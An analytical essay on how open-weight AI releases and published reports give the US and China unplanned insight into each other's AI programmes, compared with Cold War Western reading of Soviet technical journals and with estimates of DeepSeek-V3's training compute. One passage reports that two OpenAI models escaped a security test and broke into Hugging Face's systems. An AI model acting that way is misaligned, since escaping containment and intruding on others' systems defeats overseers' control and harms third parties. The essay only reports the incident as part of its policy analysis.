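# Open publication and open-weight releases as an unplanned source of transparency between the United States and China in AI

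## What the two countries publish, and why it counts as transparency

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants to know how advanced the other country's companies are. Each can learn part of this from what those companies release publicly. On 16 June 2026 Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by researchers from Tsinghua University, released a language model called GLM-5.2 that anyone could download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests American and Chinese models, downloaded it from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran it on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's online service. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks later. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest downloadable model when it was released, and it was about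 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Z.ai released the model to win customers and become known to foreign developers. It had published no results on the model's skill at cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking by malicious instructions, or its safeguards, but CAISI measured all three from the downloaded copy. Unplanned transparency is information about a state's programme that reaches a rival without any agreement, through publication meant for other purposes. A state's programme includes what private companies build, because they do most of the work in both countries.

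Information also flows from the United States to China. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"), examined the disclosure in detail on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, and cited it as evidence that American policy follows the market and pays too little attention to safety. Readers in Beijing could also learn from the disclosure that OpenAI had a model more capable than its flagship that it had not yet released.

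### Papers, weights and services

New work often appears first as a preprint, a research paper that researchers post online before other scientists have reviewed it. Preprints usually describe a method, such as a cheaper way to train a model, rather than a finished product. When a company launches a model, it may also publish a technical report on how it built the model and how the model scored on tests, usually without peer review. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks, the safety tests the developer ran, and the safeguards it added. Readers of all these documents largely have to trust the developer's account.

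Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, a benefit listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes a language model as an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system can predict text. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run, question and modify the model. They cannot repeat the training, which would also require the data and the code. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the same distinction to Scientific American, saying that open weight is not open source and that a model can be free to download while its data and history stay hidden.

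The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers hosted access. Customers send questions through a website or a programming interface (API) and get answers without receiving a copy of the model.

A company can release its model's weights and still be secretive about nearly everything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual grading of the industry's disclosures, reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from changes in the index, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Developers of open models scored above the average as a group. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best known among them, disclosed none of the key facts about their environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and neither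 did OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Stanford University (2025) lists four subjects on which the entire industry is opaque, including training data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), both of which a foreign analyst would very much want to know.

### Who publishes what

By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were releasing weights and technical reports for many of their best models, while the leading American laboratories were not releasing the weights of theirs. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), names three flagship Chinese models released that summer with complete weights: Kimi K3 from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, V4 Pro from DeepSeek, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot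 released K3's weights, technical report and key training infrastructure at the same time. In November Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the world's largest open model by number of parameters. Both outlets are official and have a story to promote, but readers can check the releases by looking for the files.

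There are exceptions, some of them large. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has opened most of its Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max, as Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. In August 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, then its strongest model, within about a week of launch, according to Zhang (2026) in the Global Times article *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. It launched a successor in November, but customers could only rent it, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

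The American pattern of keeping models closed also has exceptions. OpenAI and Google offer open-weight model families but keep their stronger systems on their own servers. Thinking Machines Lab, a US start-up, released its first open model in July 2026, and in August Meta published Muse Glimmer, which Zhou describes as the open-weight version of its strongest model. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of their best models, so a Chinese institute could not examine them as CAISI could examine GLM-5.2.

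OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or similar documents with their major models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports setting out its arguments about how much harm its models could do, and all three companies publish safety research. Chinese officials follow at least some of this. Warnings by Anthropic's researchers that AI could escape human control drew attention in China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The same month, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to the country's critical information infrastructure. A security ministry has other sources, but because both models are closed, their makers' publications are an obvious place to start.

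So American officials can run many of China's best models but often know little about how the developers handle risk, while Chinese officials can read at length about how American developers handle risk but cannot inspect their models. This division is only approximate. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing safety grades to one American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral).

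As recently as 2020, OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in detail, including the number of parameters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with that practice by leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI did publish a system card describing the model's risks with the release. The leading American companies have since taken a similar approach, publishing accounts of risks but withholding engineering details.

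Meta went the other way in the same year and released the weights of its Llama model. Many Chinese laboratories built their first systems on it (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). US export controls had cut these laboratories off from the most powerful training chips in October 2022. Then in January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 was so capable for its cost that Nvidia, the chipmaker, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Some analysts had been following DeepSeek's earlier public work for some time, and scientists abroad already knew some of its methods. The wider American debate had missed the company altogether, and few people in it had read what DeepSeek had published.

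R1 also changed minds about openness in China. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but opened up after seeing DeepSeek's success. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the country's loudest defenders of closed models, released the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Licences also loosened. DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, but a month later it let anyone use, modify and redistribute R1.

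### Why companies give their work away

Scarce computing power explains much of Chinese openness. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of American compute and was two years behind as a result. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that open weights help a company in that position. Cloud companies elsewhere can host the model on hardware they have already paid for, so it reaches more users than its maker could serve. Moonshot still earns money from subscriptions and its own API. Chinese chipmakers also benefit because they can tune their hardware to a model when they have its weights.

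Reputation and trust matter too. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that releasing a model can make a company "really famous" while some of the revenue comes back through the API. He added that a Chinese company has little choice if it wants American customers, because "people just don't accept your API". Those customers worry about sending their data to a Chinese server, and running the model on their own machines removes much of that worry. Researchers also have a motive, since open releases bring them credibility among peers abroad, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. That presumably helps with hiring, because candidates can see the work they would be joining.

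The Chinese state encourages this openness, partly to win influence in developing countries that cannot train models themselves. So far it has seen little harm in what the publications and releases reveal. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for national security, because only the United States has enough compute to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and it already has better models.

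Leading American developers face different incentives. They have spent far more on training runs, data and infrastructure, and the resulting know-how is their main advantage. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, gives this as the reason they guard their weights. Publishing safety documents gives away less of that advantage, and a system card can reassure business customers, attract safety researchers and keep regulators patient. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks the large companies in the middle and plausibly suggests that they want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Regulation also encourages disclosure. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above average on the index, though companies already willing to disclose may simply have been more likely to sign.

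These motives have little to do with what a rival government learns, and a company that stops publishing will usually do so without thinking of that government. In January 2026, for example, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and management, which cared more about API revenue. Ten months later Alibaba released Qwen4-Max as a closed model, priced at $1.50 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Moonshot still releases its weights, but its licence for Kimi K3 requires the larger businesses that host the model to sign a separate agreement, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If Moonshot gets enough chips to serve every customer itself, it will lose a main reason to give its models away. Commercial motives can also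 lead a closed company to start releasing its models openly, as they did with Baidu. Governments can intervene too, and Chinese officials have already discussed export controls on the most advanced models.

### Four features of unplanned transparency

Unplanned transparency differs from other ways states learn about each other in four respects, each of which needs a qualification: the publisher is not trying to inform a rival, anyone can read the material, nothing obliges the publisher to keep publishing, and the publisher chooses what to show.

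A publisher may know that rivals are reading. According to People's Daily, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said with some pride that Chinese open models are becoming important research samples for institutions overseas. But the purpose of the release is what matters, and Moonshot would have released K3 even if no foreign government had been interested.

A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. But they owe that duty to California, so if the state repealed the law, China would lose a source of information and have no grounds for complaint.

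Developers choose what to publish, and their choices can skew what a rival learns. By the figures in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models. In tests by CAISI (2026), some of which used non-public questions, it was about eight months behind. A developer has less control over what rivals learn once it chooses to release a model's weights, because anyone can then run tests that the developer never ran or never reported, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

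| Channel | Meant to inform the rival? | Who sees the information | Who can end the flow | Who picks what the rival sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned transparency | No | Anyone | The publisher, at will | The publisher |
| Treaty declaration | Yes | The parties to the treaty | A party, by withdrawal or breach | The declaring state, within categories the treaty fixes |
| Inspection | Yes | The inspectors and their governments | A party, by withdrawal or breach | The inspectors, within limits the treaty fixes |
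| Confidence-building measure | Yes | The governments taking part, sometimes the public | Either government, at a political price | The government giving notice |
| Satellite observation | No | The observer | The observer; the target can only hide things | The observer |
| Espionage | No | The spying state | The target, if it catches the spies | The spies, as far as they can reach |

Arms control offers examples of the planned kinds of transparency. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia sent each other data on their nuclear forces every six months and could make up to eighteen inspections a year. Under a softer confidence-building measure in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. If a government fails to send a promised declaration, the other side can accuse it of breaking its word,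 but a company breaks no promise by skipping a technical report.

Like unplanned transparency, satellite surveillance and spying happen without any agreement. But the watching state chooses what to look at and usually keeps the results secret. When the evidence is a public file, academics and journalists in any country can repeat the analysis and dispute it, and so can the company being watched.

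### Hard cases

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb, written by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report described to the American public what its money had paid for, and people who had worked on the project could now discuss only what was in the book. A Russian translation was available to Soviet readers within months. Officials in Washington had expected Soviet readers but published for domestic reasons, so the report counts as unplanned transparency, with a government as the publisher. It is a borderline case because the government had considered what a rival would gain and cut the text accordingly, which a start-up looking for customers has little reason to do.

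Hosted access is harder to classify than open weights, because the developer keeps control of the model. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 while it was still available only as a service, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. A developer can also refuse customers from a given country, record what they ask, or change the model from one day to the next. Hosted access counts as unplanned transparency as long as the developer sells to anyone, but it provides weaker evidence than weights do. When CAISI compared American models with GLM-5.2, it used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off,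 which the public cannot get. That special access is cooperation between a government and its own companies, not unplanned transparency.

Outside evaluators now work inside some American laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's. OpenAI followed with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The evaluators' published findings fit the definition because anyone in Beijing can read them and nobody wrote them for Beijing. The definition excludes what the evaluators see on the job, which is private and seen under an agreement. The published findings have an advantage over a system card because the company is no longer the only one choosing what to show. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports,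 though it can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The channel for AI incidents between the United States and China is the clearest of the four cases. It is a confidence-building measure because the two governments agreed to set it up and its sole purpose is to inform the rival. The US government announced it after a summit in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Governments can also learn about incidents from public disclosures. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, before the channel existed, Chinese officials got the same account as everyone else and had no special right to ask for more. Through a working channel, they could question the US government, and the public might never hear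 the answers.

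## What Western analysts learned from Soviet technical journals

American intelligence agencies read Soviet scientific journals throughout the Cold War, and enough of their own records are now public to judge how well this worked. Soviet scientists wrote for their colleagues and for the academies and ministries that employed them, so their journals provided unplanned transparency, much as Chinese technical reports do today. The fullest early account is J. J. Bagnall's *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes*, a confidential article that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released in 1994.

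### How the reading was organised

The work began before the end of the Second World War, when the US Army searched captured Russian and German documents for facts about Soviet military technology and a joint Army and Navy centre searched captured Japanese ones. Captured documents soon go out of date, so the CIA offices that inherited the task turned to current Soviet journals. In August 1947 they began writing abstracts of every article they could get, and they chose some articles for full translation. They could cover everything they received because there were few journals and Soviet censorship made the supply erratic.

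The number of Soviet scientific journals available to American agencies then grew from 87 in 1952 to 165 in 1954 and 328 by April 1956. The Air Force wanted as much of this material as possible and joined the CIA in summarising 58 of the journals from cover to cover. By 1956 Soviet journals were publishing articles relevant to atomic energy, guided missiles and electronics, and far more than 58 journals were now important.

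At that point the agencies took different approaches. The Air Force kept summarising whole journals, 137 of them by the time Bagnall wrote, and circulated the summaries on cards. Other agencies could not sort and store tens of thousands of cards a year, so the CIA started a twice-monthly digest for them. Its staff screened every Soviet scientific periodical, selected the research of most interest to intelligence, and added news about scientists and institutes. The CIA also produced a digest of Soviet work for the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of worldwide research that began in July 1957. It published this digest under the Commerce Department's name to hide intelligence agencies' interest.

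The agencies listed every title that reached the United States, digested or abstracted the more important articles, and fully translated only a small selection. They also used the Soviet state's own abstracts of Soviet research, which Bagnall considered excellent. The CIA estimated that translating everything would have meant 1.5 million pages a year at a cost of over six million dollars, if enough linguists could be found. Bagnall thought it a bad idea in any case, because no staff could have analysed the result.

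The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation service, translated the Soviet abstracts in physics, chemistry and biology into English. Its reports ran from 1957 to 1994, according to Readex's *Distilling the Essence of Communism*. They eventually went well beyond science to include newspaper articles, broadcasts, speeches and whole books, according to the University of Illinois Library.

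Working scientists needed entire journals in English. In 1948 a third of scientific papers in languages other than English were in Russian, but only 17 American high schools had taught Russian the year before, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017). In 1955 the American Institute of Physics, with a government grant, began publishing a complete English edition of the main Soviet physics journal. The Soviet journal grew from 1,500 pages a year to 4,500 by 1965, and the institute, unable to keep up, passed the work to a private firm, Consultants Bureau. The firm paid translators four dollars per thousand words when the usual rate was twelve.

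The US government also funded research on machine translation. In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a system with a vocabulary of 250 Russian words and six rules of syntax. In 1966, the National Academy of Sciences concluded that human translators were far cheaper, and the field collapsed.

Despite this effort, much of the literature never reached the people who could have used it. *The Organization of and Literature on Nuclear Research in the Soviet Union* (Reichardt, 1963), a study for the European atomic energy agency Euratom, found that only a small percentage of Soviet information on nuclear research reached Western scientists, although Euratom had been publishing a bulletin of available translations since 1960.

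### What the journals left out

The CIA learned a surprising amount from the early Soviet journals about what physicists were studying, but almost nothing about what engineers were making from it.

Soviet law explains much of this. Bukharin and Karpyuk (2020), in *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period*, trace the rules through Russian archives. Under a 1926 list, a discovery was a state secret only if one of two high state bodies declared it one. A resolution of 8 June 1947 reversed this presumption by making research in every field secret until it was finished and the author had permission to publish. On paper, the resolution covered even classical philology and Buddhist studies. A decree the next day established responsibility for leaks.

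In July 1947 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, stopped the foreign-language publication of three Soviet journals, saying that they presented the achievements of Soviet science to foreign intelligence services. The Russian editions dropped their English abstracts in September. The Politburo was largely right about who read the journals, since the CIA had started writing its own abstracts in August.

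The physicist Sergei Vavilov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, wrote to Stalin to ask for looser and clearer secrecy rules. A resolution of March 1948 had made "large scientific works" in modern physics secret without defining "large", and about twenty finished papers on cosmic rays were waiting for a decision. Vavilov proposed that the censors hold back only physics that had a direct or early military use, was important to industry, or had important conclusions for medicine or agriculture. This test would still have withheld nearly all practical work. He warned Stalin that secrecy kept Soviet scientists from correcting one another's mistakes, and that they would lose credit for discoveries that foreign laboratories were making within months of them. The letter seems to have had no effect.

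Soviet censorship varied by field. Mathematicians kept publishing almost as before for five years after the 1947 resolution, as Bukharin and Karpyuk show, while physicists who studied cosmic rays had to wait to publish. Anyone who judged Soviet science by how much it published could easily have overrated its mathematics relative to its nuclear physics.

Some of what was missing would never have appeared in an academic journal anyway. A ministry ran nuclear production separately from the Academy's institutes. Parrott (1981), in *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, a study for the American defence research agency DARPA, describes a separate organisation that handled classified research. Parrott also found long delays between finishing research and publishing it, so the journals showed Soviet science as it had been some time earlier. The main cause was a shortage of publishing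 capacity, though censorship may have added to the delays.

Parrott also looked at how the Soviet Union absorbed American research. In several fields this took a long time, though officials in Washington often assumed it happened immediately. To save foreign currency, the Soviet government bought few copies of important foreign journals, and institutes outside the big cities had the least access. Publishing a result gives a rival the chance to learn it, but the rival still has to obtain, distribute and read it.

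### Sputnik

In June 1957, the Soviet magazine *Radio* told its readers, most of them amateur radio operators, how to listen for Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October. The satellite would carry two transmitters, on about 20 and 40 megahertz, sending dashes alternately with a power of about one watt. The next two issues gave more detail. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence* opens with this episode. The partly declassified article comes from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

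American tracking stations were preparing to receive 108 megahertz, the frequency agreed for satellites in the International Geophysical Year, so at first they could not follow Sputnik at all. Engineers improvised new antennas, several stations were tracking it by mid-October, and the whole network was ready for the second Sputnik in early November (Gruntman, *Blazing the Trail*, 2004). NSA blamed American readers for failing to act on the announcement, and said they had perhaps not even noticed it. It added that few people in the West read such journals before Sputnik.

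Sputnik itself should not have surprised anyone in government. American officials working on the Geophysical Year had known of the Soviet plans since 1955, when *Pravda* reported them, according to a NASA historical note. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) reviews the CIA's warnings. In December 1955 the agency estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it moved the date up to that year. President Eisenhower had read the estimates and stayed calm. The public had not seen them, so newspapers announced an intelligence failure and one congressman accused the CIA of being asleep at the switch.

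Writing in the aftermath, Bagnall complained that the American press had published misleading and erroneous accounts of how the government used Soviet scientific literature, and he offered his history of the programme partly as a correction. He was defending his own side's work, so the NSA's admission of a missed warning probably deserves more weight. But the two accounts are compatible. CIA analysts were screening hundreds of journals and expected a satellite, while the engineers who needed to know its frequency did not hear of it in time because it appeared in a hobby magazine, where it was easy to miss.

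Open sources also led the CIA into mistakes. When asked at a 1956 conference whether Moscow would announce the launch date of its satellite, Soviet delegates answered that American radar would spot it within minutes. CIA analysts took this to mean the radar that watched the Kapustin Yar missile range, and concluded that the launch would probably take place in that area. Sputnik instead went up from Tyuratam, where U-2 spy planes had found missile activity by May 1957. Delegates had also spoken of launching 12 to 14 satellites, and analysts inferred from this that the Soviet programme might be twice the size of the American one. Ryan and Keeley, however, describe Sputnik as the first of a planned four.

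Other statements were ambiguous. In April 1956 Leonid Sedov, a leading Soviet space scientist, reportedly said that his country might not have its satellites ready in time. The CIA could not tell whether the project was in trouble or Sedov wanted the Americans to slow down. On 30 September 1957 the agency published a report that implied no launch was imminent, because a Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington had said the satellite was still being tested. The Soviet Union launched it on the last day of the conference.

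A CIA review later found that the March 1957 estimate had rested "more on educated guesses than on hard facts". Another review, in 1958, noted that analysts had said the Soviet Union *could* orbit a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that it would. The analysts had estimated Soviet ability well, but they had much less evidence about intentions and dates.

### Following one field for years

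Some analysts avoided the problem of scattered attention by watching a single field. The best-documented case is the study of Soviet computing at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US military. *What Did the Americans Know?* (2011), a Computer History Museum paper, describes this work. American and Soviet computer scientists exchanged visits in 1959, and in 1962 RAND hired Wade Holland, a Russian specialist with no background in computing, to translate the letters and articles that followed. Within three years about four people were working on this. They deliberately used only open material, partly to show the CIA that it could be as good as what spies collected.

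The team caught errors by comparing sources. Ware and Holland (1963), in *Soviet Cybernetics Technology*, translated material on eight computers from the Soviet bloc and noticed that an article on one of them, the BESM-II, contradicted their other sources. Over the years the team became convinced that Soviet publishers were deliberately publishing some false information about computers. NSA trusted the communications journals more. It reasoned that specialists wrote them to inform other specialists and had little motive to distort, so a reader needed only to allow for a small "bragging factor".

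Analysts who read patiently also learned things that official visits and announcements did not reveal. In 1955 the New York Times reported on its front page that a Soviet "electronic brain" equaled the best in America. Holland (1967), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, reported that in daily use the best Soviet computers ran reliably for several hundred hours, but their input and output equipment broke down nearly every day. Magnetic tapes from one machine did not work on another and could not hold information for longer than a month. Both reports may have been right, since a country can build one excellent machine and still have poor computing overall.

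RAND's greatest success, learning that the Soviet Union would copy IBM, came from a person rather than a journal. In about 1964, a very senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told the RAND team of a decision to build a family of computers closely patterned on the IBM System/360. The official Soviet history dates that decision to December 1969, at least five years later. The Soviet Union and its allies unveiled the machines in May 1973, but very little of the equipment on display was running, Holland (1974) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*. RAND's long study of the field may have made it an obvious place to take news of the decision. That study certainly helped Holland with the details, which he had to piece together from many sources because nobody had published a full description.

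Soviet engineers apparently read RAND's journal to find out what was going on in their own country. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits Vavilov's complaint to Stalin. RAND closed the journal in 1974, partly because there was less to follow once the Soviet Union was copying an American design.

In the 1980s the Foreign Applied Sciences Assessment Center (FASAC) took a different approach, asking American scientists to judge Soviet research in their own fields, according to its report *The Soviet applied information sciences in a time of change*. *Soviet Space Science Research*, another FASAC report, was the work of eight scientists who knew the published papers well and had personal contacts among Soviet researchers. After the Soviet collapse, a FASAC panel of six reported in *Climate research in the former Soviet Union* that every area it reviewed had active groups and that the quality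 of the work was mixed.

An active researcher can tell an important paper from a padded one, which a translator or general analyst often cannot. But there is little public evidence on how accurate the panels were. The panels also worked from papers that Soviet censors had cleared, although personal contacts may have filled some of the gaps.

Plans were harder to judge than past results. In 1987 American government analysts used the Soviet press and scientific literature to describe Soviet space missions planned up to 2000, in a study that the Federation of American Scientists has since made available. They may well have described the plans correctly, but the Soviet Union dissolved four years later and could not carry them out.

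### The tokamak: a published claim put to the test

Fusion research is a rare case in which Western scientists checked a Soviet claim for themselves. To get useful energy from fusion, physicists must heat hydrogen to many millions of degrees. It then becomes a plasma, a gas of loose electrons and atomic nuclei that no solid container can hold. The tokamak, a Soviet invention, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber. A strong current running through the plasma produces one of these fields.

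In 1968, at an international conference in Novosibirsk, Lev Artsimovich's group from the Kurchatov Institute reported electron temperatures of around ten million degrees in a tokamak called T-3. The plasma also lasted far longer than comparable plasmas in Western machines. Many Western physicists did not believe the temperatures. The Soviet group had inferred them from the plasma's magnetic and electrical behaviour, and a small number of fast "runaway" electrons could have produced similar readings in a much cooler plasma. Physicists also remembered ZETA, a British machine whose builders had announced fusion in 1958 and had to retract the claim within months.

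Artsimovich invited a team from Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, to bring its own instruments. In 1969 Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson and their colleagues took several tons of equipment to Moscow. They fired a laser through the plasma and analysed the light that the electrons scattered. The electrons' motion shifts the wavelength of the light they scatter, so a hotter plasma produces a wider spread of wavelengths. The method measures the bulk of the electrons, so a few runaways hardly affect the result.

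The team found electron temperatures of up to one kiloelectronvolt, or nearly twelve million degrees. Its results, published in *Nature* that November, agreed with the Soviet results wherever the team could compare the two directly. Princeton's fusion laboratory, where doubts had been strong, rebuilt its main machine as a tokamak within about a year, and laboratories in other countries built their own.

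The published claim was true. A reader who routinely discounted Soviet claims as boasting would have misjudged it, although the Soviet group's measurement methods gave reasonable grounds for doubt. Further reading could not have settled the dispute, which was over what the instruments had recorded. Settling it required Artsimovich's invitation, which was an act of cooperation rather than unplanned transparency.

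### What carries over to AI

The agencies' hardest problem was getting relevant articles to the people who needed them, and machine translation has not solved it. Anyone can now download a Chinese technical paper the day it appears and have an AI system translate it in seconds, but most people in the American debate still overlooked DeepSeek until January 2025, much as American engineers had overlooked *Radio*. Readers also have less time than the CIA did. In the 1950s, the professional societies published their abstracts six to eighteen months after the original articles, and an AI model that old may already be several releases behind.

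Allowing for a "bragging factor" still makes sense, because DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro were more flattering than CAISI's test results. But the tokamak case shows why analysts shouldn't apply the same discount to every claim, and a discount is less necessary in AI because outsiders can often run the tests themselves. Analysts can also use a publisher's interests to predict what it will leave out. Soviet censors held back practical applications, and AI companies hold back training data and computing budgets that competitors could use. These omissions are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the work.

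The 1958 review's distinction between what a country can do and what it will do applies equally to AI. A technical report can show that a company knows how to train a certain kind of model, but it rarely reveals when the next one is coming or how the company plans to use it.

The largest difference between the two cases is that open weights give analysts the work itself, while Soviet journals only described it. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, but Western physicists needed an invitation to Moscow before they could check T-3. A Chinese institute studying closed American models is closer to the position of those physicists in 1968, because it can read impressive results but depends on the developer for any closer look. Weights can also be used as released, whereas the American engineers who drew on a Soviet paper about radio waves to design stealth aircraft still had to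 build the aircraft. Reading papers still has some value, because weights do not show how a company trained its model. An analyst has to piece that together from papers, as Holland did with the Soviet copies of IBM's machines.

Analysts also work more openly now. The CIA concealed its role in one of its digests by using the Commerce Department's name. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, publishes under its own name, so Chinese developers can read its findings and dispute them.

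Ownership matters most when the flow of publications changes. The Soviet state owned its institutes and decided what they could print. An increase from 87 to 328 available journals in four years was therefore evidence of a policy change in Moscow, and a joint committee of American agencies watched for such changes. A halt in publication could be just as informative, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov found in 1942 when American papers on uranium fission stopped appearing. Most AI laboratories are companies, and each makes its own decisions within the limits its government sets. Alibaba's reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed is therefore more likely to be its revenue from renting out the model than a policy set in Beijing, where a CIA analyst of the 1950s would have looked for an explanation.

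## Estimating a rival's progress from its papers and reports

A technical report on a language model often contains enough numbers for an outsider to estimate how much computing went into the model. American officials are particularly interested in such estimates because US export controls aim to limit the computing power that Chinese laboratories can get. The best-known case is V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the model's weights in the last week of December 2024.

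### From a report to a compute estimate

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text and then adjusting its parameters to make the right answer more likely. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

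The word "active" matters because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small selection of its parts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, so an analyst who put the larger number into the rule would overstate the compute eighteenfold. DeepSeek gave the amount of training text as 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

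The true total is somewhat higher, because the rule ignores smaller jobs such as comparing the tokens of a passage with one another.

The next check is whether DeepSeek's chips could have done this much work in the time it reported. DeepSeek said that pretraining, the main stage of training, took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Dividing the work by that time, about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. V3's training therefore ran at about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. No large training run gets near the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory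 or from other chips.

Meta reported that the largest version of Llama 3.1, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, has 405 billion parameters and took 30.84 million H100-hours to train on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same division gives about 341 trillion operations per second for each chip, close to DeepSeek's speed, so DeepSeek's low total did not depend on implausibly fast chips. Llama needed more than eleven times as much computing as V3, mainly because it uses all its parameters on every token. Anyone can inspect this difference in design in the released files.

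The report's other figures also agree with one another. DeepSeek reported that training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million for all 14.8 trillion. On the 2,048 chips it described, that would take 54 days, which fits the "less than two months" DeepSeek reported. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour.

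These checks show that DeepSeek cannot have trained V3 in a tenth of the reported hours, because the chips would have had to exceed their peak speed. It also cannot have done the work in the reported time on the same number of A100s, an older Nvidia chip that peaks at 312 trillion operations per second.

But a plausible speed does not prove the figures are true. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours as it reported, the calculation would have given the same speed. Outsiders can count the parameters in the released weights, but they cannot reliably recover the number of training tokens.

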